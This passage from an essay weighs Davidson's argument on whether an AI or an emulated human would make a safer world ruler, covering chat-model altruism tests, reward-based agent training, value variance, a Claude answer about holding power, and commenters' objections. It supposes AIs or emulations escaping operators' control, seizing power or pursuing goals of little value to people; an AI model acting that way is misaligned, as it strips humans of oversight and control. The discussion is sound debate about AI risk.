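Davidson's optimism relied on the behaviour of chat models at the beginning of 2025. Based on simulated games about sharing and cooperation, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's model Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Westerner, and that most other models were about as altruistic as that person or slightly less so. But the models, unlike the humans they were compared with, had nothing to gain or lose in these games.

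Davidson warned that this evidence might not last, because he expected later systems to learn mostly from long tasks in automated environments, where a program scores the result. Such training rewards steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't require, and has little to do with kindness. An AI with these drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people. A commenter thought Davidson's view might be right for models trained mainly on human text with a little human feedback, but would be wrong once developers relied heavily on rewards for results. Developers have since moved much further in that direction, so Davidson's caveat now matters more than his starting point. A polite chatbot from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 agent that works for hours with little supervision.

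### A person who didn't seize power

Much of Davidson's case against human rulers concerns people who take power, which is a reason to think much worse of them. That reason would not apply to an emulated person chosen by a committee, at least until the emulation tried to escape its operators' control. A committee could also choose someone better than a random person, which removes some of the advantage Davidson gives to AI.

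The evolutionary argument still applies in full. The emulation's brain would have been shaped by the same evolution as everyone else's, and by a life in which selfishness was sometimes rewarded. Its operators could watch it after the scan but would have had no control over how its character formed. Careful selection would reduce the risk of revenge or cruelty but not eliminate it. Davidson also argues that humans are more likely than AIs to make stupid and very damaging mistakes, for instance when handling threats, but he accepts that a human who followed an AI's advice could do as well as an AI.

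For a fair comparison, the alternative should also be an AI that humans put in charge. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a vision of humanity in the care of a powerful AI that loves it, in effect a benevolent dictator. If nobody has seized power, the averages in the invented example are what matter, and the AI's is higher, at 1 against 0. But the AIs also vary more. About 2% of them would score below −5, compared with practically none of the people, although real people vary more than the example's curve allows. When the possible loss is ten times the gain, a 2% chance of a dreadful outcome can outweigh a better average.

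One commenter asked Claude whether a later version would serve as a guardian, a branch of a world government with a fixed term and a vote on whether to continue. Claude said it was reluctant to take power, worried that power would corrupt its values, and wanted strong checks. Any sensible candidate for emulation would give similar answers, so they are weak evidence of how Claude or an emulated person would behave after ten years in office.

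Another commenter thought that most human takeovers would be easier to recover from, partly because outside influence can change a human ruler's mind. Someone replied that such a ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to make their power permanent.

The choice between a human and an AI ruler may also be less clear than these comparisons assume. A third commenter pointed out that anyone who took over the world would do most of their observing, deciding and acting through AI, so an emulated ruler could end up approving plans it didn't understand. A should also be the value of the best alternative, and a runaway AI is the worst one. Governments might delay the most powerful systems or divide control of them among several institutions. If any such option is realistic and worth more than nothing, and the loss is ten times the gain, the emulated person would again need a better than 91% chance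 of ruling well.
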